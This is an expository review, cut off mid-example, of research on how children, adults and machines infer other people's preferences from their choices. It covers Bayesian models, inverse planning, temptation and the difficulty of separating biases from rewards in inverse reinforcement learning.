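To learn from the puppet, a child has to accept that it might like something the child does not. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) looked for the age at which children begin to accept this. They offered 159 children, aged 14 or 18 months, fish-shaped crackers and raw broccoli, and almost all preferred the crackers. The experimenter tasted both foods, showing delight at one and disgust at the other, then held out a hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

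When the experimenter had enjoyed the broccoli, 69% of the 18-month-olds who gave any food offered broccoli, compared with 12.5% of the 14-month-olds. When the experimenter had enjoyed the crackers, 76% of the older children and 72% of the younger ones offered crackers. The older children therefore weren't just getting rid of the food they disliked.

The 12.5% represents one child out of eight. Most 14-month-olds gave the experimenter nothing, especially when she had enjoyed the broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some were puzzled by her preference. The 69% represents 18 children out of 26, and the younger half of this group did no better than chance.

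*Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) provides firmer evidence about the younger children. The researchers gave a similar test to 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months. Thirty-four offered the food they themselves liked, 15 offered the food the experimenter liked, and six offered nothing.

The age at which children understand that tastes differ is less certain. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked parents whether their child understood that other people might like broccoli even if the child didn't. They estimated that half of children understand this by 28 or 29 months. Repacholi and Gopnik cite a study of speech in which children were around 30 months old when they first talked about two people feeling differently about the same thing. Handing someone broccoli may require less understanding than talking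 about tastes, or parents may overlook what their children know. According to Hobbs and Spelke (2015), the wider evidence on how toddlers understand desires is conflicting.

### The Bayesian Occam's razor

Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger children's mistake could be a sensible conclusion from limited evidence. They compare two theories a child might hold, a simple one in which everyone has the same preferences and a flexible one in which each person has their own.

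The flexible theory can account for anything the simple one can, but it spreads its probability over many patterns of agreement and disagreement, so it gives less to the pattern in which everyone agrees. If people mostly agree, the learner shifts belief towards the simple theory, which made that agreement more probable. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. It follows from Bayes' rule even if the learner has no prior bias towards simplicity.

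Suppose people take the food they prefer 90% of the time, and a child sees herself and her mother each choose once from a pair of foods. If they share a preference but the child doesn't know which food they prefer, the probability that both take the first food is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. If their preferences are unrelated, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each agreement therefore favours the simple theory that they share preferences by 1.64 to 1, and agreement on nine pairs of foods favours it by about 86 to 1.

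Now suppose that they differ on a tenth pair, with the child always taking crackers and her mother always taking broccoli.

| Times each has chosen from the tenth pair | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86 to 1 for the simple theory |
| 1 | 31 to 1 for the simple theory |
| 2 | 4 to 1 for the simple theory |
| 3 | 2 to 1 for the flexible theory |

People occasionally choose against their own preferences, which could easily explain a single disagreement but is very unlikely to explain the same disagreement three times.

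A child who holds the simple theory treats all the choices she has seen as evidence about one shared taste. Most of those choices are her own, so she offers the experimenter a cracker. A child who holds the flexible theory ignores her own tastes and relies on the experimenter's reaction to the broccoli.

Lucas and colleagues simulated a child who watches herself, a parent and a sibling choose food. The simulated child switched from the simple theory to the other as she saw more choices. But when both theories started out equally probable, the simulation predicted that very inexperienced children would offer broccoli more often than slightly more experienced ones, and Repacholi and Gopnik's results don't show this pattern. The predictions fit the data better when the researchers gave the simple theory a prior probability of 90%. The researchers also chose the family's tastes themselves, so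 the simulation shows that the change could be rational, but not that this is why children change.

Lili Ma and Fei Xu tested the idea more directly by having 16-month-olds watch an actor choose a boring toy six times. The infants later offered the actor a boring toy 44% of the time if the actor had passed over a larger number of exciting toys, but only 9% of the time if boring toys had been the only ones available. This fits the account, since stronger evidence of an unusual taste should sway a child who is still undecided.

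Doan and colleagues tried to bring the change about in the 40 infants who had failed their test. They showed half of them two adults who liked different toys, and the other half two adults who liked the same toys. Immediately afterwards, seven of the 20 infants in each group offered the experimenter the food she liked. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen the adults disagree did so, compared with seven of the 20 who had seen them agree. Seeing people disagree seems to help, but a learner who simply updated by Bayes' rule would have improved at once. The infants may have been tired at the end of the first session, or they may have needed time to absorb what they had seen.

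A child who hands over the broccoli may still not understand that tastes are personal. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, point out that the child could believe that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas. Under this third theory, tastes differ between groups but not within them, so the child should expect the next adult to want broccoli too. The original experiment did not test this. In their own experiment, Schünemann and colleagues asked young children about wicked desires, which seem good only to the person who has them. The children understood these as well as ordinary desires, which suggests that children come to see desires as personal, though perhaps later than 18 months.

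A developer who has seen only a few choices from each user faces a similar problem. Until there is enough evidence that users consistently differ, a single set of preferences for everybody may predict choices better than a separate set for each person.

### What adults read into a choice

Suppose Alice orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie. If hers was the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the sandwich to get it. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested how well adults make such inferences. "Inverse decision-making" is the paper's name for running a model of choice backwards, from a choice to the preferences behind it. Other researchers have used this method to infer goals from people's movements and to allow for false beliefs.

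In one experiment, 85 students received cards showing 47 choices between bags of sweets. The chooser always took a bag containing a particular sweet, X, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. Some students instead ranked choices between sets of electric shocks, judging how well the person tolerated shock X.

Jern and colleagues work through some of the choices in a simplified case. Each sweet has a 60% chance of having a utility of 1 and a 40% chance of having a utility of 2, so before seeing a choice the observer expects X to have a utility of 1.40.

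| Bag taken | Bags left | Expected utility of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 |

In the top row, the person would have got X either way. In the next row, almost anyone would take two sweets over one. The bottom row is the most informative because the person turned down two alternatives and gained only X.

The model's ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, although the researchers had not fitted it to the students' answers. When Jern and colleagues ranked the choices only by how surprising they were, the correlation for sweets was 0.74. Taking one of four bags that all contain X is fairly surprising, because a random chooser would take that bag only a quarter of the time, but it doesn't show whether the chooser likes X.

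Earlier theories in social psychology used rules to infer preferences directly from the features of a choice, such as "the more someone gave up, the more they wanted what they took". Jern and colleagues built a model with ten such features, including the number of unchosen options and whether X was in all of them. They fitted it to some of the choices and tested it on others.

| Model | Correlation for sweets | Correlation for shocks |
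|---|---|---|
| Inverse decision-making | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Weighted features | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Weighted features, with a penalty on large weights | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The evidence for inverse decision-making is therefore strong for sweets but much weaker for shocks. For 21 of the 39 students who ranked shocks, a model with one feature fitted better, though the best feature varied among students. People may reason differently about things nobody wants, or they may use a simple rule when the task is harder.

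The students also departed from the model when a choice was uninformative. They ranked cards with only one bag below cards on which every bag contained X, although neither kind of card shows whether the person likes X. They may have noticed more easily that a person with one bag had no choice.

Rules about features can also conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and A, leaving two bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes a bag with only X, leaving two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more, but Rachel took nothing except X. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson found that people saw stronger evidence of a preference in choices like Rachel's, but he had no rule to explain it. The choice model explains it because a strong liking for X makes Rachel's choice more probable than Lee's, which also depends on how much he likes A. Twenty people whom Jern and colleagues asked about such a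 pair also tended to see stronger evidence in Rachel's choice.

Another experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. Observers who expected this would learn nothing from seeing someone make the same choice again. The 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, as the softmax rule implies. But Jern and colleagues doubt that anyone expects a person to waver between $10 and $20, so observers probably expect more noise in some choices than in others.

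The sweets had no names, so the students had no reason to expect one to be more popular than another. In ordinary life people do have such expectations, and may base them on their own tastes. Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky found that people's opinions of political candidates influenced their guesses about what others thought of the same candidates, even when they knew that the others had voted differently. Adults seem to give their own tastes some weight when judging other people's, even though they know that tastes differ.

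### Predicting generous and selfish players

Generosity, unlike a preference for sweets, affects other people. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people judge one another's generosity, using what they call the Utility Bayesian Model. In their game, one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. In the simplest version of the model, a payment's utility is the chooser's payoff times one weight plus the other player's payoff times another. The observer considers all combinations of weights and uses the softmax rule to compute the likelihood of the choice under each.

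To test the model, the researchers had 83 students watch four computer-controlled players and predict their choices.

| Player | Weight on own payoff | Weight on the other's payoff | Gives up 2 so that the other gains 4? | Takes 4 at a cost of 2 to the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Competitive | 1 | −1 | No | Yes |
| Masochistic | −1 | 0 | Yes | No |

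One choice is rarely enough to identify a player's type. Suppose an observer considers only these four types, starts with equal priors and assumes β = 1. If a player gives up 2 so that the other gains 4, the player is 47% likely to be a utilitarian and 47% likely to be a masochist, who likes to lose. If the same player then takes 4 at a cost of 2 to the other, the probability that the player is a utilitarian rises to 85%.

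Judging by their predictions, the students did not sort the players into a few types. Stanley and colleagues scored each model by its total loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the predictions people made.

| Model of the observer | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model (a fine grid of weights) | 5,811 |
| Best of more than 15,000 models with a few types | About 8,470 |
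| Never learns from the player's choices | 10,684 |
| Uses only the player's latest choice | 12,058 |
| Knows the four true types and how common they are | 17,381 |

The model given the true types had the highest loss because the students did not start with that information. Its priors were also fixed in advance, whereas the researchers fitted the Utility Bayesian Model to each student. The best model with a few types is therefore a fairer comparison, but it still did clearly worse than the Utility Bayesian Model.

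These scores measure how well each model predicted the students' responses, not how often the students were right. In separate simulations, the model's estimates of a player's concern for others had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values after 24 choices. The players' preferences in the experiment were unusually easy to infer because the players never acted out of character and the students saw them choose many times. With less evidence, people might well rely on types.

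In a second experiment, 73 students played with one another. Most put positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. The students correctly expected others to care mainly about themselves. They also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choices showed that people minded being ahead more.

### Recording the options

A developer who stores only what users chose is like a child who sees someone take five red discs from a box but can't see what else was in it. The record also needs to include the options users passed up, even those that are easy to miss. For example, a user who is offered only one song could still turn the music off, so playing the song reveals a little about their preferences, unless the app started it automatically.

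It can also be unclear what counts as a separate option. Economists illustrate this with a commuter who can drive or take a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the softmax rule counts it as another option, so choosing to drive looks like stronger evidence that the commuter likes driving. But the commuter doesn't care about the colour of the bus, so the evidence should be no stronger than before.

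The flowers in Squirrel's box raise the same question. If he first chose between discs and flowers and then took a toy of that kind, the number of flowers would not matter, and five discs would be equally good evidence from the 50% box and the 18% box. The children drew a stronger conclusion from the 18% box, which makes sense if an indifferent squirrel grabs whichever toy is nearest. A film service that shows one comedy and nine similar thrillers has to decide whether its users choose among individual films or choose a genre first. An indifferent user would pick the comedy 10% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so the choice is much weaker evidence of liking comedies if users choose the genre first.

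A person's choices sometimes cannot show which of two preferences they have, because both preferences favour the same options. Stanley and colleagues give the example of dividing a fixed sum. When a person with $10 gives $3 to a stranger, the stranger gains and the gap between them shrinks, so either concern for the stranger or dislike of inequality could explain the gift. More choices of the same kind will not separate the two motives as long as the giver keeps at least half. A choice between $5 each and $5 for the chooser with $8 for the stranger would separate them, because someone who cares about the stranger's gain would take the unequal option and someone who dislikes inequality would take the equal one.

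## Inferring what someone wants when they are mistaken or tempted

An observer who knows all of someone's options can still misjudge what that person wants if the person was wrong about those options. Suppose a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to buy lunch from the Korean one. He chose Korean food over Lebanese, but most people who watch him conclude that he wanted something else and had hoped to find it behind the building.

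To reach that conclusion, an observer has to consider the whole walk and what the student could see along the way. Psychologists model this as inverse planning. The observer assumes that people plan their movements to get what they want, given what they believe, and works backwards from the movements to the wants and beliefs. Inverse planning extends the inverse decision-making of the sweets experiment from single choices to sequences of choices.

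### Working backwards from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea with animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. In their model, each step costs the dot a little until it reaches its goal, so it tends to take a short path, and the softmax rule allows for some wrong turns. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | path, maze) ∝ P(path | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

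where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The maze matters because it determines which other paths the dot could have taken. Suppose the dot goes round a wall because there is no other way past. If this path is equally consistent with goals A and B, each goal keeps a probability of 50%. Suppose instead that the wall has a gap, and that using it would save four steps on the way to B but add one step on the way to A. If each step lowers utility by one unit and β = 0.5, a dot heading for A goes round the wall 62% of the time and a dot heading for B only 12%. Going round the wall now makes A 84% probable.

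The researchers told 16 people that the dots were aliens and asked them to rate how likely each goal was at various points in 99 clips. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had earlier on. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the predictions of four models of the observer.

| What the observer assumes | Goal at the current point | Earlier goal, in hindsight |
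|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is whatever the latest move headed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last model is a simple rule that uses only the alien's latest move. It did almost as well as the best model because the latest move pointed to the right answer in most clips. The models differed more when the latest moves fitted both A and B. If an alien had earlier gone round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but under the simple rule the two were about equally likely.

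### The food-truck experiment

The model of the aliens assumed that they could see the whole maze. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), the walker was a student who could see only what was in his line of sight. He was looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots, where any of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) might be parked. He could see the near spot from his office but had to walk round a building to see the far one.

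The student would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, or stayed at the second if he had liked Lebanese best. So he probably likes Mexican best, and he must have thought there was some chance of finding the Mexican truck.

The more he likes Mexican food, the less likely the Mexican truck has to be there for the walk to be worthwhile. Suppose Korean food is worth 6 to him, Mexican 10 and Lebanese 2, and walking round the building subtracts 1 each way. Stopping at the Korean truck gives him 6. If he goes to look, he ends up with 9 if the Mexican truck is there and 4 if it isn't and he walks back, so he should go only if he thinks the probability is above 40%. If Mexican food were worth 20 to him, the threshold would fall to about 13%. An observer who sees him walk therefore has to infer his preference and his belief together, because he may like Mexican food mildly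 and be fairly confident the truck is there, or like it a lot and think the chance is small.

The model assigns probabilities to combinations of desires and beliefs. For each combination, it calculates what the student would see, how he would update his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and how likely he would be to take each step under the softmax rule. Sixteen people watched animations of the student's walks and rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each truck and what he had first believed was in the far spot.

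In a second experiment, 176 people saw 19 paths and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the walker liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. On one path, the walker looked north, went west, then returned north to eat. Most people inferred that he saw B in the north, went looking for A, found it closed in the west, and went back to B.

| Model of the observer | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
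|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes that the walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes that walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The researchers calculated these correlations on scenarios they had held back when fitting each model. The full model did best overall. An observer who thinks the student already knows where the trucks are can't explain why he went to look, and one who thinks walking takes no effort learns little from a detour.

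The evidence is weaker for beliefs. A rule based on movement predicted people's ratings about as well as the full model did, although the rule's predictions fell into two clusters while the ratings varied more smoothly. The fit for desires is also less detailed than 0.91 suggests. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and within a type the model's predictions about desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

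Baker and colleagues left another five scenarios out of the analysis because they showed paths no rational walker would have taken. They also point out that people may expect others to be more rational than they are. This expectation may do little harm when someone is walking to lunch, since people probably plan short walks well, but it could mislead an observer when someone acts against their own plans.

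### Temptation and the donut shop

People often act against their own plans. Many people offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 prefer to wait the extra day, but some of them take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. Someone who discounted the future by the same percentage each day would never switch, because the extra day would always reduce the money's value to them by the same percentage.

Hyperbolic discounting does predict the switch. It multiplies the utility of anything d days or steps away by

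1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. Seen from 30 days earlier, the same two sums are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the larger one looks better.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) added this kind of discounting to inverse planning. They distinguish naive planners, who expect to keep valuing things as they do now, from sophisticated planners, who know that a temptation will grow stronger as it gets closer and plan around it.

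Their main example is a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a branch, and ends up eating donuts. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that branch and reaches the café. Both could have the same preferences, as these invented figures show: a donut is worth 6, a meal at the café is worth 10, and k = 1.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value seen from the start |
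|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop, in another direction | 6 | 0.86 |
| Donut shop on the short route | 7 | 0.75 |
| Café by the short route | 9 | 1.00 |
| Café by the long route | 10 | 0.91 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route. After six steps, the donut shop is one step away and the café is three. The donut is now worth 6/2 = 3 and the café 10/4 = 2.5, so she gives in. Beth foresees that she would also give in on the short route and end up with a donut, which is worth only 0.75 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. If that route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

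An observer can infer a lot from Alice's walk alone. If she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had simply wanted to go to the café, she would have walked past the second shop. If Alice is naive, with k = 1 and donuts worth 6, the café must be worth at least 8.6 for her to set out for it and less than 12 for her to give in. But she might instead prefer the second branch, not know that the nearer one was open, or choose erratically.

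The model includes all these possibilities, and each hypothesis combines utilities, beliefs about which places are open, a type of planner, a value of k and a value of β. For example, Beth's detour also passes a noodle shop that might be closed, so she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café.

### Do people reason this way?

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to compare the model with people's judgements. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town, and they saw two earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

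In the second experiment, 31 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's walk and 40 did so for Beth's, without being told what the walker liked or knew. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also gave those explanations higher probability. This is another case of the Bayesian Occam's razor, since temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's utility falls in a narrow range.

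The third experiment is the most relevant to preference learning. Fifty people saw one person make two trips to the donut shop and one to the café, by Beth's long route. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, although counting visits would suggest a preference for donuts. The probability was higher when the model's prior made very erratic choice less likely. A version without hyperbolic discounting favoured donuts and attributed the detour to random error.

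Of the 50 people, 54% (about 27) chose the café. This shows that many people don't simply count visits, because if people did, almost everyone would have answered "donuts". But it doesn't show that most people infer a preference for the café, because if everyone had answered by tossing a coin, there would have been about a one in three chance of at least 27 choosing it.

A system that gets this wrong may still predict behaviour well. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes they could quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model that assumes the smoker likes smoking could predict every cigarette correctly. Similarly, a system that learned only to predict Alice's lunches might direct her to the donut shop.

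The better model relies on a judgement that Alice's real preferences are her utilities before discounting, so it treats what she wanted at the start of the walk, rather than at the shop door, as what she really wants. Many people would agree with that judgement, but nothing Alice does on the walk shows that it is right.

### The perfectly perverse chooser

The problem also arises without temptation. Suppose someone always picks donuts over salad. Two explanations predict the same choices: they like donuts and always choose what they like, or they hate donuts and always choose whatever they like least.

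In the softmax rule, the perverse person has a negative β. Changing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every probability the same, so an observer who starts out thinking the two descriptions equally likely will still think so no matter how many times they see the person choose a donut.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

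Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The planner can still ignore the reward in all of them. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever a system does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

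Armstrong and Mindermann find that favouring simpler explanations leads a learner to some very unhelpful ones. One might expect it to rule out perverse choosers and planners that ignore rewards, since these seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The table applies their argument to the person who went to the donut shop twice and the café once.

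| How the person plans | What the person values |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead but sometimes gives in to temptation | The café more than donuts |
| As above, but treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward | Donuts more than the café |
| Always takes these walks, whatever the rewards | Nothing |
| Always takes the most rewarding next step | Each step they took, for its own sake |
| Always takes the least rewarding next step | Every step except the ones they took |

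The pairs in all five rows predict the same walks. Any successful pair can generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The pair in the third row is little more than a description of the behaviour plus a zero, so it is close to the simplest possible. Even if the shortest description of someone's behaviour mentioned their real goals, we could use the same description in the third row and treat it as a habit.

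Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any explanation we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than these. A reasonable pair has to specify in detail how far each action departs from what the person wants. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. If they are right, the simplicity prior does harm by favoring unreasonable explanations. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, an explanation that takes 100 more bits than a description of habits starts out about 10^30 times less probable.

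The reversed planner in the second row is a weaker case. Its program is about as long as the first row's, but the two could still differ by several bits. If reversing everything takes ten extra bits, the prior favours the ordinary explanation by about a thousand to one. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Choosing that language would then be an assumption about people, the kind of assumption the simplicity prior was supposed to replace.

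People agree fairly often about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. One might be that people are usually roughly competent at getting what they want. The children who watched the squirrel puppet similarly assumed that it took toys it liked.

This answer seems right. The proof shows that we can't learn preferences from behaviour with no assumptions about people, or with only a preference for simplicity. It doesn't show how strong the additional assumptions need to be, or how much harm they do if they are slightly wrong.

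### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible about people's biases, because assuming the wrong one can lead to odd conclusions. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

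The researchers therefore trained a neural network to act as the planner and learn the biases. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids with rewarding and unpleasant squares. Some were naive or sophisticated about temptation, some were short-sighted, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Half also chose partly at random. All the learning methods assumed that a person plans the same way on every grid.

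That assumption isn't enough, since a consistently perverse person also meets it, so the researchers tried two others. One was that they already knew what the person wanted on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, so the network could learn the person's biases there first. The other was that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to copy an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

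They scored each method by planning a route based on the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the true reward the route earned. These results are for a simulated person who planned perfectly.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly on new grids | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 26% | 98% |
| Network that first learned from known rewards | 62% | 87% |
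| Network that started near optimal | 64% | 89% |
| Network without either assumption | 72% | 3% |

The network with no assumption to guide it predicted actions best but was the worst at inferring what the person wanted. A developer who chose a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen one that earned almost no reward. As the proof shows, the network could divide the behaviour between planner and reward in any way that fitted. The exact planner had the opposite result. Its predictions were less accurate partly because several moves are often equally good and it couldn't tell which one the person would make.

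Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helps, but that using a neural network as the planner does more harm than good. This was true when the simulated people's behavior had no noise, because the exact planner then always did better than the network that learned from known rewards. With noise, that network did better in five cases out of six. For one simulated person who was noisy but otherwise optimal, it got 91% of the possible reward and the exact planner got 9%. The size of these gaps reflects the networks of 2019. A better network might close some of them, but it would still need an assumption to tell what a person likes from what they dislike.

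### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A system that knows how a person is irrational can sometimes learn more from them than from someone perfectly rational. For example, someone who always takes the drink they prefer never shows how strong the preference is, but a softmax chooser occasionally takes the other drink, and an observer who knows β can infer the strength from how often that happens.

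Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many systematic biases can also help an observer infer what someone wants. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and overconfidence in their control over events, and measured how much probability an observer gave to their true preferences. In small artificial worlds, almost every bias had at least one setting at which an observer who knew about it learned more from the biased person than from a rational one.

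They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences were. One who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they drove off the road to overtake.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true preferences |
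|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The observer would get 25% by guessing, since there are four possibilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to behave short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though this would presumably be unsafe on a real road.

The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the observer treated biased people as softmax choosers, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In the donut shop example, suppose someone values the café one unit more than donuts but gives in to temptation on eight trips out of ten. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 1, and starts with even odds on a one-unit preference either way, will end up 99.75% sure that the person prefers donuts, whereas an observer who ignored the trips would still give even odds.

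Even an inexact model of the bias could help. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed softmax. Observers who got the form of short-sightedness wrong did better too. But these results came from simulations, where the researchers knew which bias each person had. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody has a list of their true preferences to check the inferences against.

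### How accurate must the model be?

No model of people is perfect, so ideally a small mistake in the model would cause only a small mistake about preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small mistake in the model can cause a large one about preferences, but that the mistake about preferences stays small under a condition that many ordinary biases seem to meet.

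Their negative result applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any angle of a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour, there is a possible person who acts almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose true reward is very different from the one the system infers. To construct this person, the researchers changed the probabilities only for the exact actions in the record. If the record contains a turn of 12.381 degrees, the person has a special tendency to turn by 12.381 degrees but not by 12.380. Real people are unlikely to have biases this specific.

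The positive result assumes that the probability of an action changes smoothly with the reward and has a single peak. The exact condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of the probability curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under that condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the model and the person

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If a person chooses donuts 80% of the time, a model that predicts 70% has a mismatch of 0.026, and one that predicts 75% has a mismatch of 0.007. Halving the error in the predicted percentage therefore cuts the limit on the squared error to about a quarter, and the limit on the typical error to about half.

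Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated biases and then with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and mixed it in varying proportions with a model of a near-perfect pilot. The more the mixture resembled the real players, the closer the system's estimate was to the pad's true position.

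This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve models of human behaviour. However, the analysis assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the model of the person were exactly right, so it leaves out the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In the game, the only unknown was the position of the pad. Everyone wanted to land on it, so there was no need to consider whether players were trying to avoid it and failing.

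The condition can also fail, as it does in a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues give. They warn that a developer who relies on the limit in such a case could get a very bad result without knowing it.

### Work since 2025

More recent papers start from this ambiguity. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known or someone can label them, and training a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour. This resembles Shah and colleagues' use of known rewards, but without a separate model of the planner. The labels are difficult to obtain because, as Chan and colleagues had pointed out, researchers have to infer a real person's rewards from that person's behaviour or reports, so they need assumptions about the person before they can label anything.

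Other work makes the usual calculations easier while keeping the softmax assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the task, which engineers call inverse reinforcement learning, to standard statistical steps and separates two sources of error. The system may estimate the behaviour badly, which better statistical methods can fix, or people may not choose as the model assumes. In the second case, the method still produces a definite reward, but it may not be the person's real one. A good fit does not rule this out, because some reward will fit any behaviour in which every action has at least a small chance of being chosen.

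Economists have long worked on a similar problem, using models of how people make a series of choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects that work to inverse reinforcement learning. It covers a 2022 proof that if a system observes behaviour in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the rewards it infers will carry over to new environments, even if it can't determine them completely. This helps with ambiguities that remain when the choice model is right, but not with the perverse chooser, because that chooser is perverse in every environment.

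Beliefs can be ambiguous in the same way as rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an AI agent's behaviour can reveal about how it believes the world works. Different beliefs may fit everything the agent has done so far but lead to different actions when circumstances change, so the paper works out which actions remain possible. For example, if Beth took her detour to avoid the donut shop, she will probably take it again tomorrow. If she was hoping for noodles and has now learned that the noodle shop is closed, she will take the short route.

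## Praise and punishment as messages to a learner

Alice and Beth were only trying to get lunch, but someone who praises a child or scolds a dog is trying to change what the learner does next. To interpret this feedback, the learner needs a model of how people teach as well as a model of how they choose.

Psychologists have long treated rewards and punishments as incentives. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often because it wants more biscuits. Engineers use the same principle in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and settles on those that bring the most reward over time. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give rewards in a way that suits such a learner.

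### A dog that walks in circles

Suppose Fido's owner wants him to walk four steps along a garden path and into the house. She gives him 1 point for each step towards the house, including the last, and takes away half a point for each step back. The day ends when he goes in, or after ten steps.

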